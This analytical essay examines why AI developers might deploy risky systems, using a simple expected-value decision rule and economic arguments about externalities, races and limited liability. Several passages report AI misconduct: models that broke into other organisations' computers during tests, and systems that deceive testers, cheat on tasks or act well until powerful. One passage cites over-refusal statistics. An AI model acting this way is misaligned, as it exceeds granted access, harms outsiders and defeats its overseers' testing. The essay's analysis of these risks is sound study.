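# Safety Risk as a Competitive Disadvantage, and Why Developers May Build Risky AI Systems Anyway

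## What a dangerous system costs the firm that builds it

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, quotes the statement at the start of an economic analysis of the race to build such systems. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. The company told investors that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

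These warnings raise the question of why a profit-seeking firm would build a system that might cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means harm so large that the developer could not repair it or pay for it, up to human extinction. A firm that causes one stands to lose its customers and its money, and the people who run it might lose their lives.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about AI systems that behave well enough to be worth selling but are still dangerous. Many unsafe products would not sell. If engineers could not make planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes year after year. Similarly, if nobody can give a house-cleaning robot the right objectives, we should expect few profitable robots on the market, and therefore little harm from them. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues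 aims its developers did not intend, could be both marketable and dangerous, especially if it behaves well during tests and badly afterwards.

### Whose safety

A firm has quite different reasons to protect its customers, itself and everyone else, so using the word "safety" for protecting all three makes the problem look simpler than it is.

Customer safety means protecting buyers from harm caused by the product, such as a coding assistant deleting their files. Customers can often notice this kind of safety and pay for it, so the market gives firms some reason to provide it, though the incentive is uneven. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The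 language model's provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of the value its spending creates.

A dangerous system can harm its developer's finances, reputation, computers and staff, even when no customers are involved. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour inside the company could therefore spoil that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models, as Nolan reported.

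According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on people who neither built the system nor bought it, which can leave companies with too little reason to prevent those harms. One of the report's examples is a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The product's price doesn't reflect the harm to the victims. Economists call this an externality, a cost of someone's choice that falls on other people.

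Human extinction would hit customers, developers and bystanders, but a lesser disaster might ruin many bystanders and leave the developer in business. A share prospectus mainly covers risks to the developer, because its purpose is to tell investors what could hurt their investment. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company said little about the risks to everyone else.

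### Building, internal use and release

An AI system can create danger at three stages, and the firm makes a separate decision at each. The first is building, which means training and testing the system. The second is internal use, or internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making the system available only to the organisation that developed it. The third is public release, which makes it available to customers or to anyone who wants it.

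An AI system can do damage during testing, before it is released. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Carlsmith calls the extreme version "unintentional deployment", in which a system gets out of its test environment and gains influence that nobody decided to give it. Incidents during testing also delay the developer's work. Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and some cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

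Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The most valuable work these systems can do there is AI research. Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could go wrong without any public release. A system that secretly pursues its own aims could gather access and resources while helping to build its successors, or a company could use its private systems to accumulate power without outsiders detecting it.

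In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future top models for internal use only, or whether to train them at all, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The pressures on the firm also differ from stage to stage. Customers can punish a bad release by leaving, but they can't punish a training run they have never heard of. By the time a firm considers release, it has already spent the money on training, so that cost no longer counts against going ahead.

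### The decision rule

Carlsmith breaks the choice into what the decision-makers believe about the system, the costs and benefits they expect if it turns out safe or unsafe, and what else they could do instead. A single line of algebra captures most of this. The developer goes ahead if

(1 − q)B − qL > A

where the letters have these meanings:

- B is what the developer gains if nothing goes wrong.
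- q is the believed risk, the probability of catastrophe that the developer assigns.
- L is the developer's loss, the part of a catastrophe's cost that the developer itself would bear.
- A is the value of waiting: what the developer gets if it delays, tests longer or builds something safer.

The true risk, p, is the actual probability of catastrophe. The rule omits p because people can act only on what they believe the risk to be, but p still determines how often catastrophes occur.

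The left-hand side is the average of two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The firm collects B with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q. Suppose B = 10, L = 100 and A = 6, in billions of dollars, and the developer correctly puts the risk at 5%, so q = p = 5%. Going ahead is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Waiting is worth 6, so the firm waits.

How small would the risk have to be for the firm to change its mind? Setting the two sides equal and solving for q gives

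q = (B − A) / (B + L) = 4/110, or about 3.6%.

The denominator is B + L because in a catastrophe the firm suffers the loss L and also misses the gain B. The numerator, B − A, is the extra profit from not waiting. A firm with little to gain from haste will accept very little risk.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system, but their scale is not absurd. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion, so a loss of 100, in billions of dollars, would take most of such a firm's money. For comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts, defines a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale.

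The rule treats a 5% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 5, though a cautious board would consider the gamble worse. It also assumes that a catastrophe wipes out the whole gain, but Carlsmith points out that a firm might profit for a while from a system that later turns on people. Finally, it represents the danger as one number for one decision, whereas models that run over time use a hazard, the rate per month or per unit of progress at which a catastrophe may occur. Carlsmith calls the cost-benefit picture a toy model, and real decision-makers may not make this calculation at all.

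Not every developer is motivated only by profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Executives may also care about strangers. In the rule, a developer with such concerns behaves as if L were larger.

### Where the argument can fail

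In the base case self-interest is enough to make the firm wait. Changing any one of three terms reverses the decision.

| Case | Going ahead is worth | Waiting is worth | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4.5 | 6 | waits |
| L is 50 instead of 100 | 7.0 | 6 | goes ahead |
| q is 2%, while p stays at 5% | 7.8 in the developer's eyes, 4.5 in fact | 6 | goes ahead |
| A is 3 instead of 6 | 4.5 | 3 | goes ahead |

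With the other numbers fixed, the firm goes ahead if its own loss, L, is below 70, however much other people stand to lose. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put in, is one reason why L may be much smaller than the total harm. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that deploy AI agents, writes the expected damage to everybody as (1 + e) × p × L, where p × L is the firm's expected loss and e × p × L is the expected loss to outsiders.

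Suppose e is 9, so that a catastrophe costs the firm 100 and the world 1,000, and everyone agrees that the risk is 1%. The firm values going ahead at 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 and proceeds. Counting everyone's losses, the same choice is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. (This counts only the firm's gains. Including benefits to customers would raise the figure.) With these numbers, the firm accepts any risk below 3.6%, while a decision-maker who counted all the harm would accept only risks below about 0.4%. For risks between those two figures, going ahead is in the firm's interest, but everyone else would want it to refuse.

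Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where people who emit carbon seldom suffer much from their own emissions. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since a bad enough AI failure could quickly harm the people who caused it.

The argument can also fail if the developer misjudges q. A developer that puts the risk at 2% when it is really 5% will go ahead and, on average, end up 1.5 worse off than if it had waited. This can happen even without a conflict of interest. Such mistakes are easy to imagine if the tests look nothing like real use or if the system deceives its testers.

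The remaining variable, A, depends on other people's behaviour. Tan explains that in standard investment theory, waiting is worth more when a mistake would cost more, but less when a rival might come first. In a race, the developer that arrives first gains a large prize. A developer in a race gives up more by waiting when the safety-performance trade-off is steep, meaning that the effort or restrictions that make a system safer also make it slower to build or less useful. A rival's accident can also hurt a firm that waits. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could expose its own business to public backlash and sweeping regulation. In the base case, the developer goes ahead once A falls below 4.5, even though it has judged the risk correctly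 and would bear the full 100 itself.

Since each firm's A depends on what the others do, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In a simple example, two developers are both in the base case. Waiting is worth 6 to each if the other also waits and 3 if the other goes ahead, while going ahead is worth 4.5 either way. If both wait, a firm that went ahead alone would get 4.5 instead of 6, and if both go ahead, a firm that stopped alone would get 3 instead of 4.5. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but when both go ahead, both firms are poorer and more exposed to catastrophe than if both had waited.

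A limit on speed or risk that binds every developer would let the two firms move together. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators in whether or not other developers do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company's spokesperson went somewhat further in November, telling Mills that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

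## The view that a dangerous system is a bad product

A developer collects B, the gain if nothing goes wrong, only if people want to use its system. Besides the house-cleaning robot that hardly anyone would buy, Carlsmith gives the example of self-driving cars. They will probably be quite safe by the time they are common, and maybe too safe, because slightly less safe ones could have replaced dangerous human drivers earlier.

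Carlsmith treats this as the natural expectation unless someone has a good argument against it, and he thinks he has one. In 2021 he put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%. Still, there are substantial reasons to expect developers to be cautious, and they affect different terms of the decision rule.

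### Why a firm might refuse for its own sake

An AI system is useful only if it does roughly what its users want. It has to interpret instructions with common sense, check in when it is unsure and not cheat on the task. Even a very capable system is worth little if it doesn't do these things. Carlsmith gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It seemed to contain a good deal of basic medical knowledge, but users had trouble getting at it, partly because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text rather than to help people. In this case alignment, the work of making a system pursue the aims its developers intend, makes a better product.

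A developer can have this reason for caution without worrying about catastrophe. In the base case, where B is 10, A is 6 and L is 100, the developer accepts a risk it believes is no higher than 3.6%. If unreliability cuts B to 7, the limit falls to 1/107, or about 0.9%. If it cuts B to 6, the developer waits even when it thinks the risk is zero, because the safer alternative earns just as much.

A developer whose system does serious harm after release may also face lawsuits, new regulation and lost orders, as Boeing did after the crashes of its 737 MAX, and these costs raise L.

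A dangerous system could also kill the people who decide to release it. Carlsmith writes that everyone involved in creating a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to make sure that it never gets out. Executives can't pass this risk on to shareholders the way a company can pass on a fine. Polluters and careless manufacturers seldom face anything similar, which makes this the most distinctive part of the argument. But fear of death doesn't reliably deter people. Many have knowingly risked death for power, glory, their country or a scientific discovery, and Carlsmith expects that some would do so again if the risk seemed small and the reward great. One release may also add very little to the total danger, which makes it easier to approve.

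Competition doesn't automatically cancel these incentives. Drug companies gain a lot by being first to sell a medicine, yet the industry has not raced to the bottom on safety. Carlsmith suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the minimum level of safety. Regulation and liability come from the state, so the drug industry is weak evidence for what customers and fear would achieve alone.

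### Failures that come early enough to fix

Caution helps only if developers notice problems while they are still small. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought they probably would when AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, interviewed him for *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). His extremely rough guess was that there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who focus on humanity's long-term future.

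His main reason was gradual progress. If AI improves step by step, systems should fail in survivable ways before they can fail in ways that kill everyone. He expected researchers to then fix the underlying fault, rather than just patch the symptom and release the system again. He also thought the institutions building AI would be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

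His other reasons were more tentative. He expected more powerful systems to be easier to understand, because they would come to use the same concepts as people, such as cause, object or deception. He also doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and a general intelligence serving it, which is an assumption behind many arguments for AI risk. When an interviewer asked why that would make AI safer, he said he didn't know that it would, but that it made him less confident in those arguments.

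Shah knew that a lot depends on whether developers fix causes or symptoms, and that other researchers disagreed with him about it. He gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research after people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and he thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. But the example only partly supports his argument. It shows that a visible flaw attracts research, and also that firms keep selling a flawed product while the research goes on. That may be sensible when the harm is limited and people can correct it later, but not when the flaw could cause a catastrophe.

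Anthropic temporarily halted some training and testing after its models broke into other organisations' computers. This fits his expectation somewhat better, because the failure was visible and came well before any catastrophe, and the developer responded even though doing so put it at some disadvantage.

Shah's 90% also leaves more danger than the word "optimist" suggests. A developer in the base case that put the risk of one system at 10% would value going ahead at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and would refuse. (His figure covers advanced AI in general, so it can't stand in for the risk of a single system.)

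By December 2025 Shah was leading Google DeepMind's work on alignment and safety for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. In an interview recorded that month, in which he spoke for himself and not for the company, he still thought that catastrophic misalignment would probably not happen. The arguments he had seen made it plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but none persuaded him that it was the default outcome. He agreed, for example, that developers could easily train their systems to deceive by mistake. But developers will train systems on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, he said, so the natural prediction is a system that cheats to get a high score within that time. An ambition to take over the world would need a much longer horizon.

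He was not much reassured by how well the models of the time behaved, because he had always worried most about systems whose reasoning people could no longer follow, and those did not exist yet. He also granted that a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed at behaving badly. In that case, safety methods that developers had tested only on weaker systems would have to work on the first system strong enough to defeat them.

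His account of the companies had changed more than his overall view. In 2019 he had expected careful institutions. Now he advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic about safety proposals rather than as adversaries. The companies do care, he said, but a model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast, speaking many languages and being safe. A change that improves one of these can worsen others in ways nobody predicted, so a company can take on only a few safety improvements at a time. If he is right, a company can pass over even a safety measure that needs few resources, because its engineers have so many other requirements to attend to.

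### Cautious buyers and bold ones

Customers can supply some of the caution that a busy developer lacks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from their adoption, and argue that adoption is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A major reason is safety, since it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave outside its tests.

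One of their cases is a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting treatment for sepsis rather than predicting the disease. Failures like this make hospitals wary, but the tool had passed its tests and reached patients before anyone found the fault.

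Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with important jobs only after it has done minor ones reliably. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write.

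Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets don't always reward safety. Races to the bottom have been extremely common, and they list steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and clothing factories in the United States. Firms could push the cost of accidents onto other people, and customers had trouble judging how safe a product was. The races ended when regulation made the firms pay. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI races to differ by sector. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well and the more aggressive Cruise did not. In social media, TikTok's success pushed its competitors to fill their feeds with more algorithmic recommendations, and neither users nor regulators did much to make the companies careful. People can usually tell whose product failed when a car crashes, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do.

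Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of the essay's analysis, and they admit an important exception. A company might be so large that its failure takes civilisation down with it, in which case it would be little consolation that the company also went out of business. They propose spreading power more widely and making society more resilient, and they don't suggest that customers would prevent such a failure.

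*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect much faster progress, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious buyers, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. After a July 2025 update, the social network X's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of violent and abusive posts. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned. The reply also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use began without any decision by a hospital or law firm, so their slow procedures did not delay it.

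The figures on doctors and lawyers are weaker evidence against this view than they first appear. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still chooses the treatment, and a product that is safe enough for that job may be far too unreliable to run a ward. Grok is harder to reconcile with the view, because it survived a grotesque public failure even though everyone knew whose product it was. But the damage was mostly to reputations, so we can infer little from it about how users would respond to a system that had killed people.

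The AI Futures Project argues that AI companies themselves face few regulations, know better than anyone how to use AI, and have little to stop them from using each new model immediately. When a developer uses its own system for research, it is both buyer and seller, so there is no separate customer whose caution could delay or prevent the system's use.

Members of both camps later published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025. They agreed that adoption would stay fairly gradual until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that on the current path AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. This is a large concession for anyone who relies on the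 market for safety, because customers can't reject a product over a defect that neither they nor the seller can see.

Some customers want the dangerous feature. A criminal, for example, would consider a model that can break into computers a good product. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, which is a slow process. Their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

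### The safety that customers don't pay for

People who disagree about whether competition helps or hurts safety often mean different things by "safety". Allan Dafoe, director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind according to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, encountered this problem with an earlier essay. *AI governance* (Dafoe, 2020) argued that when safety comes at the expense of performance, intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety.

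A critic replied that competition often makes products safer. Parents pay extra for safe baby products and drivers pay extra for safe cars, so manufacturers advertise safety. The critic thought that when firms skimp on safety, it is usually because customers don't value it. Few car buyers chose seat belts, for example, when they were an optional extra. The critic still expected competition to make AI less safe, but only because an unsafe system endangers outsiders. If AGI threatened to kill only its developers and their customers, the critic argued, AI safety would not be a big problem.

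Dafoe answered that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than the safety of customers. He agreed that firms will provide whatever safety helps them win, so he proposed using "safety" only for what remains after setting aside everything that contributes to performance. He also didn't accept that the whole problem is risk to outsiders, since a competitor can rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up.

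The decision rule can express his definition. Suppose a safety measure costs c, changes the developer's gain from B to B + g, and lowers the believed risk from q to r. Going ahead with the measure is worth (1 − r)(B + g) − rL − c, and going ahead without it is worth (1 − q)B − qL. Subtracting one from the other shows that the measure pays for itself if

(1 − r)g + (q − r)(B + L) > c

Here (1 − r)g is the measure's effect on the product, and (q − r)(B + L) is the value of reducing the danger.

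In the base case, suppose a measure costs 0.2 and lowers the believed risk from 5% to 4%. The lower risk is worth 0.01 × 110 = 1.1 to the firm. If customers like the measure and it adds 0.5 to the gain, its total value is 0.48 + 1.1 = 1.58, which exceeds its cost, so the firm adopts it. If the measure makes the system slower and reduces the gain by 1.5, its total value is −1.44 + 1.1 = −0.34, so the firm leaves it out, even though it would have cut the believed risk by a fifth.

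A developer that sees no danger, so that q and r are both zero, adopts a measure only if g is greater than c. Competition for customers can lead developers to adopt those measures even if no one worries about catastrophe, and Dafoe's residual consists of all the other measures. His definition makes it almost automatically true that competition neglects "safety", so it can't settle the argument with the critic. To settle it, they would need to find out how much of the work that prevents catastrophes also improves the product.

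### What safety training costs

Some safety work pays. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of how much training models to avoid harmful or biased answers can achieve, write that it has been "instrumental in their commercial deployment". Few companies would give customers a chatbot that insults people.

Researchers have mostly studied the other side of the ledger, which they call the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

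tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

where both scores come from the same tests of general ability. A positive tax means that safety training made the model worse at ordinary work, and a negative one would mean that it made the model better.

There is good evidence that the tax can be positive. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces it back to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to withstand deliberately misleading pictures. The survey also describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues used two sets of safety examples to train a reasoning model, which works through problems in writing before it answers. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. Other researchers had reduced the loss but not quite removed it, and the survey's definition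 of the tax treats some loss as inevitable.

Calling the safety tax "inevitable" now looks too strong. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced a training method designed to preserve general abilities. It beat existing methods on seven safety tests, with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of the tax to a common training method in which a model learns to imitate complete answers that it didn't write. This changes the model's behaviour throughout the answer, including in parts unrelated to safety, which disturbs its reasoning. The paper instead has the model write its own answers and corrects mainly the few words that determine whether it helps. This gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, and more resistance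 to unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions).

Developers can also intervene earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns language, and found only a marginal effect on general abilities. The paper also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is simple to add to their existing process and reduces the model's abilities very little, which fits Shah's description of his employer.

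Customers care about more than general ability. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested how often models refuse questions about the cultures of 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones. In some cases the model's internal probabilities matched the answers that people in the country gave, so the model refused questions it could have answered. Larger models were not reliably better or worse in this respect. Within two model families, refusals increased with each further stage of training, which suggests that the training recipe is responsible. Refusing reasonable questions makes a product worse and may not make its users any safer.

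These studies measure different things under the same name. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test models, recommends measuring safety, usefulness and user preferences together, without assuming that improving one must worsen another. That seems right for the kind of safety in these experiments, and the trend supports the bad-product view. If much of the tax comes from clumsy methods, better methods can reduce it, and a developer gives up little by using them.

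But the experiments mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it. A developer worried about catastrophe has more expensive options, such as testing for another six months, limiting what the system can do without permission, or not building it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the safety-performance trade-off becomes steep when a person has to approve every action an AI system takes, because most of the benefit of automation disappears. Either the person starts approving everything without looking, or a less safe competitor wins. They have more hope for monitoring and periodic audits, which interrupt the work less. A low tax on training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is almost no evidence of what these measures would cost, and they make up much of Dafoe's residual.

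### Systems that pass their tests

Usefulness also works against caution, because it is hard not to deploy a system that performs superbly in testing. Carlsmith illustrates this by imagining that scientists genetically engineer a species of chimpanzee much more intelligent than humans, keep the animals in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, clean energy technology, cancer treatments and military strategies, but they don't care about helping people and would take power if that got them more food and entertainment.

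The scientists might contain the chimpanzees well at first. Then a pandemic starts, and everyone knows the chimpanzees could design a vaccine quickly. A candidate realises they could help him or her win a senate race, and a general sees a way to gain military dominance. People who refuse the chimpanzees' help start losing to those who accept it. As people rely on the chimpanzees for more and more, the chimpanzees get opportunities to seize power that they never had in the laboratory. Carlsmith thinks the temptation to use them could be too strong for some people, even if those people knew or strongly suspected that the chimpanzees would turn on them in some circumstances.

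The analogy is more useful for understanding demand for AI systems than for judging their danger. One of its premises is that the chimpanzees are disposed to take power, which is what Shah doubts about AI systems. Carlsmith himself notes elsewhere that people will be able to control many aspects of how they build an artificial mind. The story does show that a product can be both extremely valuable and extremely dangerous, and that its value gives people a reason to give it more influence.

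Carlsmith accepts that even reckless developers will test a system extensively, and that nobody will deliberately release one that is already blatantly disobeying them. The bad-product argument therefore applies only to systems that misbehave where someone can see it. Tests can miss other misbehavior because developers can't try every situation a system will meet, especially when the world is changing and they don't understand how the system works inside. The system may also learn new things after release, or it may have deceived its testers.

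In the decision rule, good test results raise the expected gain B and lower the believed risk q, but the true risk p may not change. Suppose impressive tests move B from 10 to 11 and q from 5% to 2%, while p stays at 5%. Going ahead then appears to be worth 0.98 × 11 − 0.02 × 100 = 8.8. It is really worth 0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 100 = 5.5, which is less than the 6 the developer would get by waiting.

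## The view that most of the harm falls on others

A developer that judges the risk correctly may still go ahead, because other people would suffer most of the harm. In the base case the firm waits because a catastrophe would cost it 100, but a firm can lose 100 only if it has 100. Suppose it owns just 20, in billions of dollars, and the risk is still 5%. After a catastrophe a court may order it to pay 100, but it will be bankrupt once it has paid 20. Going ahead is therefore worth

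0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9.5 − 1 = 8.5

Waiting is still worth 6, so the firm goes ahead. The highest risk it will accept rises from 3.6% to 4/(10 + 20), or 13.3%. The less a firm owns, the more risk it accepts:

| The firm owns | Highest risk it accepts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 26.7% |
| nothing | 40% |

A firm that owns 20 can lose at most 20, so it makes the same choice whether the damage would be 100 or 100,000. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies this reasoning to the companies building the most capable AI systems, whose liability stops at what they can pay while victims bear the rest of the loss.

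Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a firm that goes bankrupt also loses its future profits, so a firm with good prospects has more to lose than its current assets. But if the government considers an industry too important to fail, a firm in that industry can expect to be rescued after a disaster, which reduces what it stands to lose.

### Firms that can't pay

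Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such people and firms behave. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, when it should not build one at all. It may also spend too little on making the plant safe.

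In the model, a firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident does harm H, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)H

A firm that owns only W, where W is less than H, minimises x + p(x)W instead. (This assumes that it cares only about the average outcome. Shavell also covers firms that dislike risk.)

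For example, suppose that p(x) = 5%/(1 + x), with x in billions of dollars, and that H is 100. A firm that could pay the full 100 would spend about 1.24 on care and cut the risk from 5% to 2.2%. A firm that owns 20 would do best to spend nothing, because its expected loss without any care is only 5% of 20, or 1, and any spending on care would cost it more than it saved. Shavell proved more generally that a firm that is fully liable for any harm it causes takes no care if its assets are below a certain level, and that above that level its care increases with its assets.

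Trout expected the AI industry's main problem to be judgment-proofness, meaning that developers couldn't pay the damages they owed, but concluded that it probably isn't. Trout considered whether developers could pay a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it, and many start-ups could not. In 2025 Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. By late 2026, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than enough to pay.

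But a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. Damages of several trillion dollars would exceed what any of these companies could pay, so all of them are judgment-proof against the worst outcomes. Trout's result is reassuring about accidents on the scale of a large oil spill, but it has little bearing on much worse ones.

### Risking extinction for a cheaper lawyer

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace argues that many people would have good personal reasons to deploy AI systems even if they knew the systems might wipe out humanity. She is responding to the idea that almost nobody would do so. Her version of the argument applies even to people who care about humanity, and it doesn't depend on bankruptcy.

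In one of her examples, a person is choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. The person believes that the AI lawyer has bad goals of its own, and that humanity is gradually losing power as money and resources move to systems like it. The person cares about this, but hiring one AI lawyer adds very little to the problem, and hiring the human instead would cost $9,900 more.

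Her other example is closer to the decision inside a developer. Someone has to choose between deploying the largest model so far and trying to call off the project. They believe models will threaten humanity's existence at some scale, but they don't know which, and they put the chance that this model is large enough at 1%. Humanity's future matters a great deal to them, but less than ten times as much as their own career, which would suffer badly if they called off the project.

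This person has even more reason to deploy than Grace's wording suggests. If they value humanity's future at ten careers, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad to them as losing a tenth of a career. If calling off the project would end their career, stopping would make sense only if they valued humanity's future at more than a hundred careers. Few people behave as if they valued strangers that much. Grace notes, for instance, that few people give away much of their money, even though someone poorer would gain more from it.

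Going ahead seems to add even less risk if somebody else would do the same thing anyway. If there is a 90% chance that a colleague or another company would deploy an equally dangerous model, stopping this one lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Grace describes a situation in which everyone expects others to use dangerous systems enough to destroy humanity in the long run. People who would have refused if the decision were theirs alone then have a reason to join in.

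People also give little weight to harm that is decades away. Grace expects that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come at least decades after the decisions that caused it, and people would enjoy the benefits in the meantime. A coal company, for example, might profit for years from an AI system that aggressively pursues coal mining, even if the system eventually gains enough resources and control to mine destructively.

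The decision rule shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the catastrophe would come 30 years later, and the firm discounts future money by 10% a year. A loss of 100 then counts as about 5.7 today. The firm also keeps the whole gain, B, because it has 30 years to collect it, so it goes ahead if

10 − 5.7q > 6

which is true for any risk below about 70%. The managers who approve the system may discount the future even more steeply, since they often hold a post for only a few years.

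Carlsmith adds that many small contributions can together cause a catastrophe, even if no single system or decision does. Suppose 100 firms each release a system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every firm is in the original base case and would bear the full loss of 100. Each values going ahead at 8.9 and waiting at 6, so they all go ahead, and none is reckless by its own standards. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It would be lower if the systems tended to fail together.

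Grace's argument shows that people could have these incentives, but not how often they would act on them. Someone who would feel terrible about a 1% risk might resign, and her examples leave out laws, colleagues and public anger. Still, the argument is hard to dismiss because it assumes only ordinary people with ordinary ambitions.

### Making the developer pay

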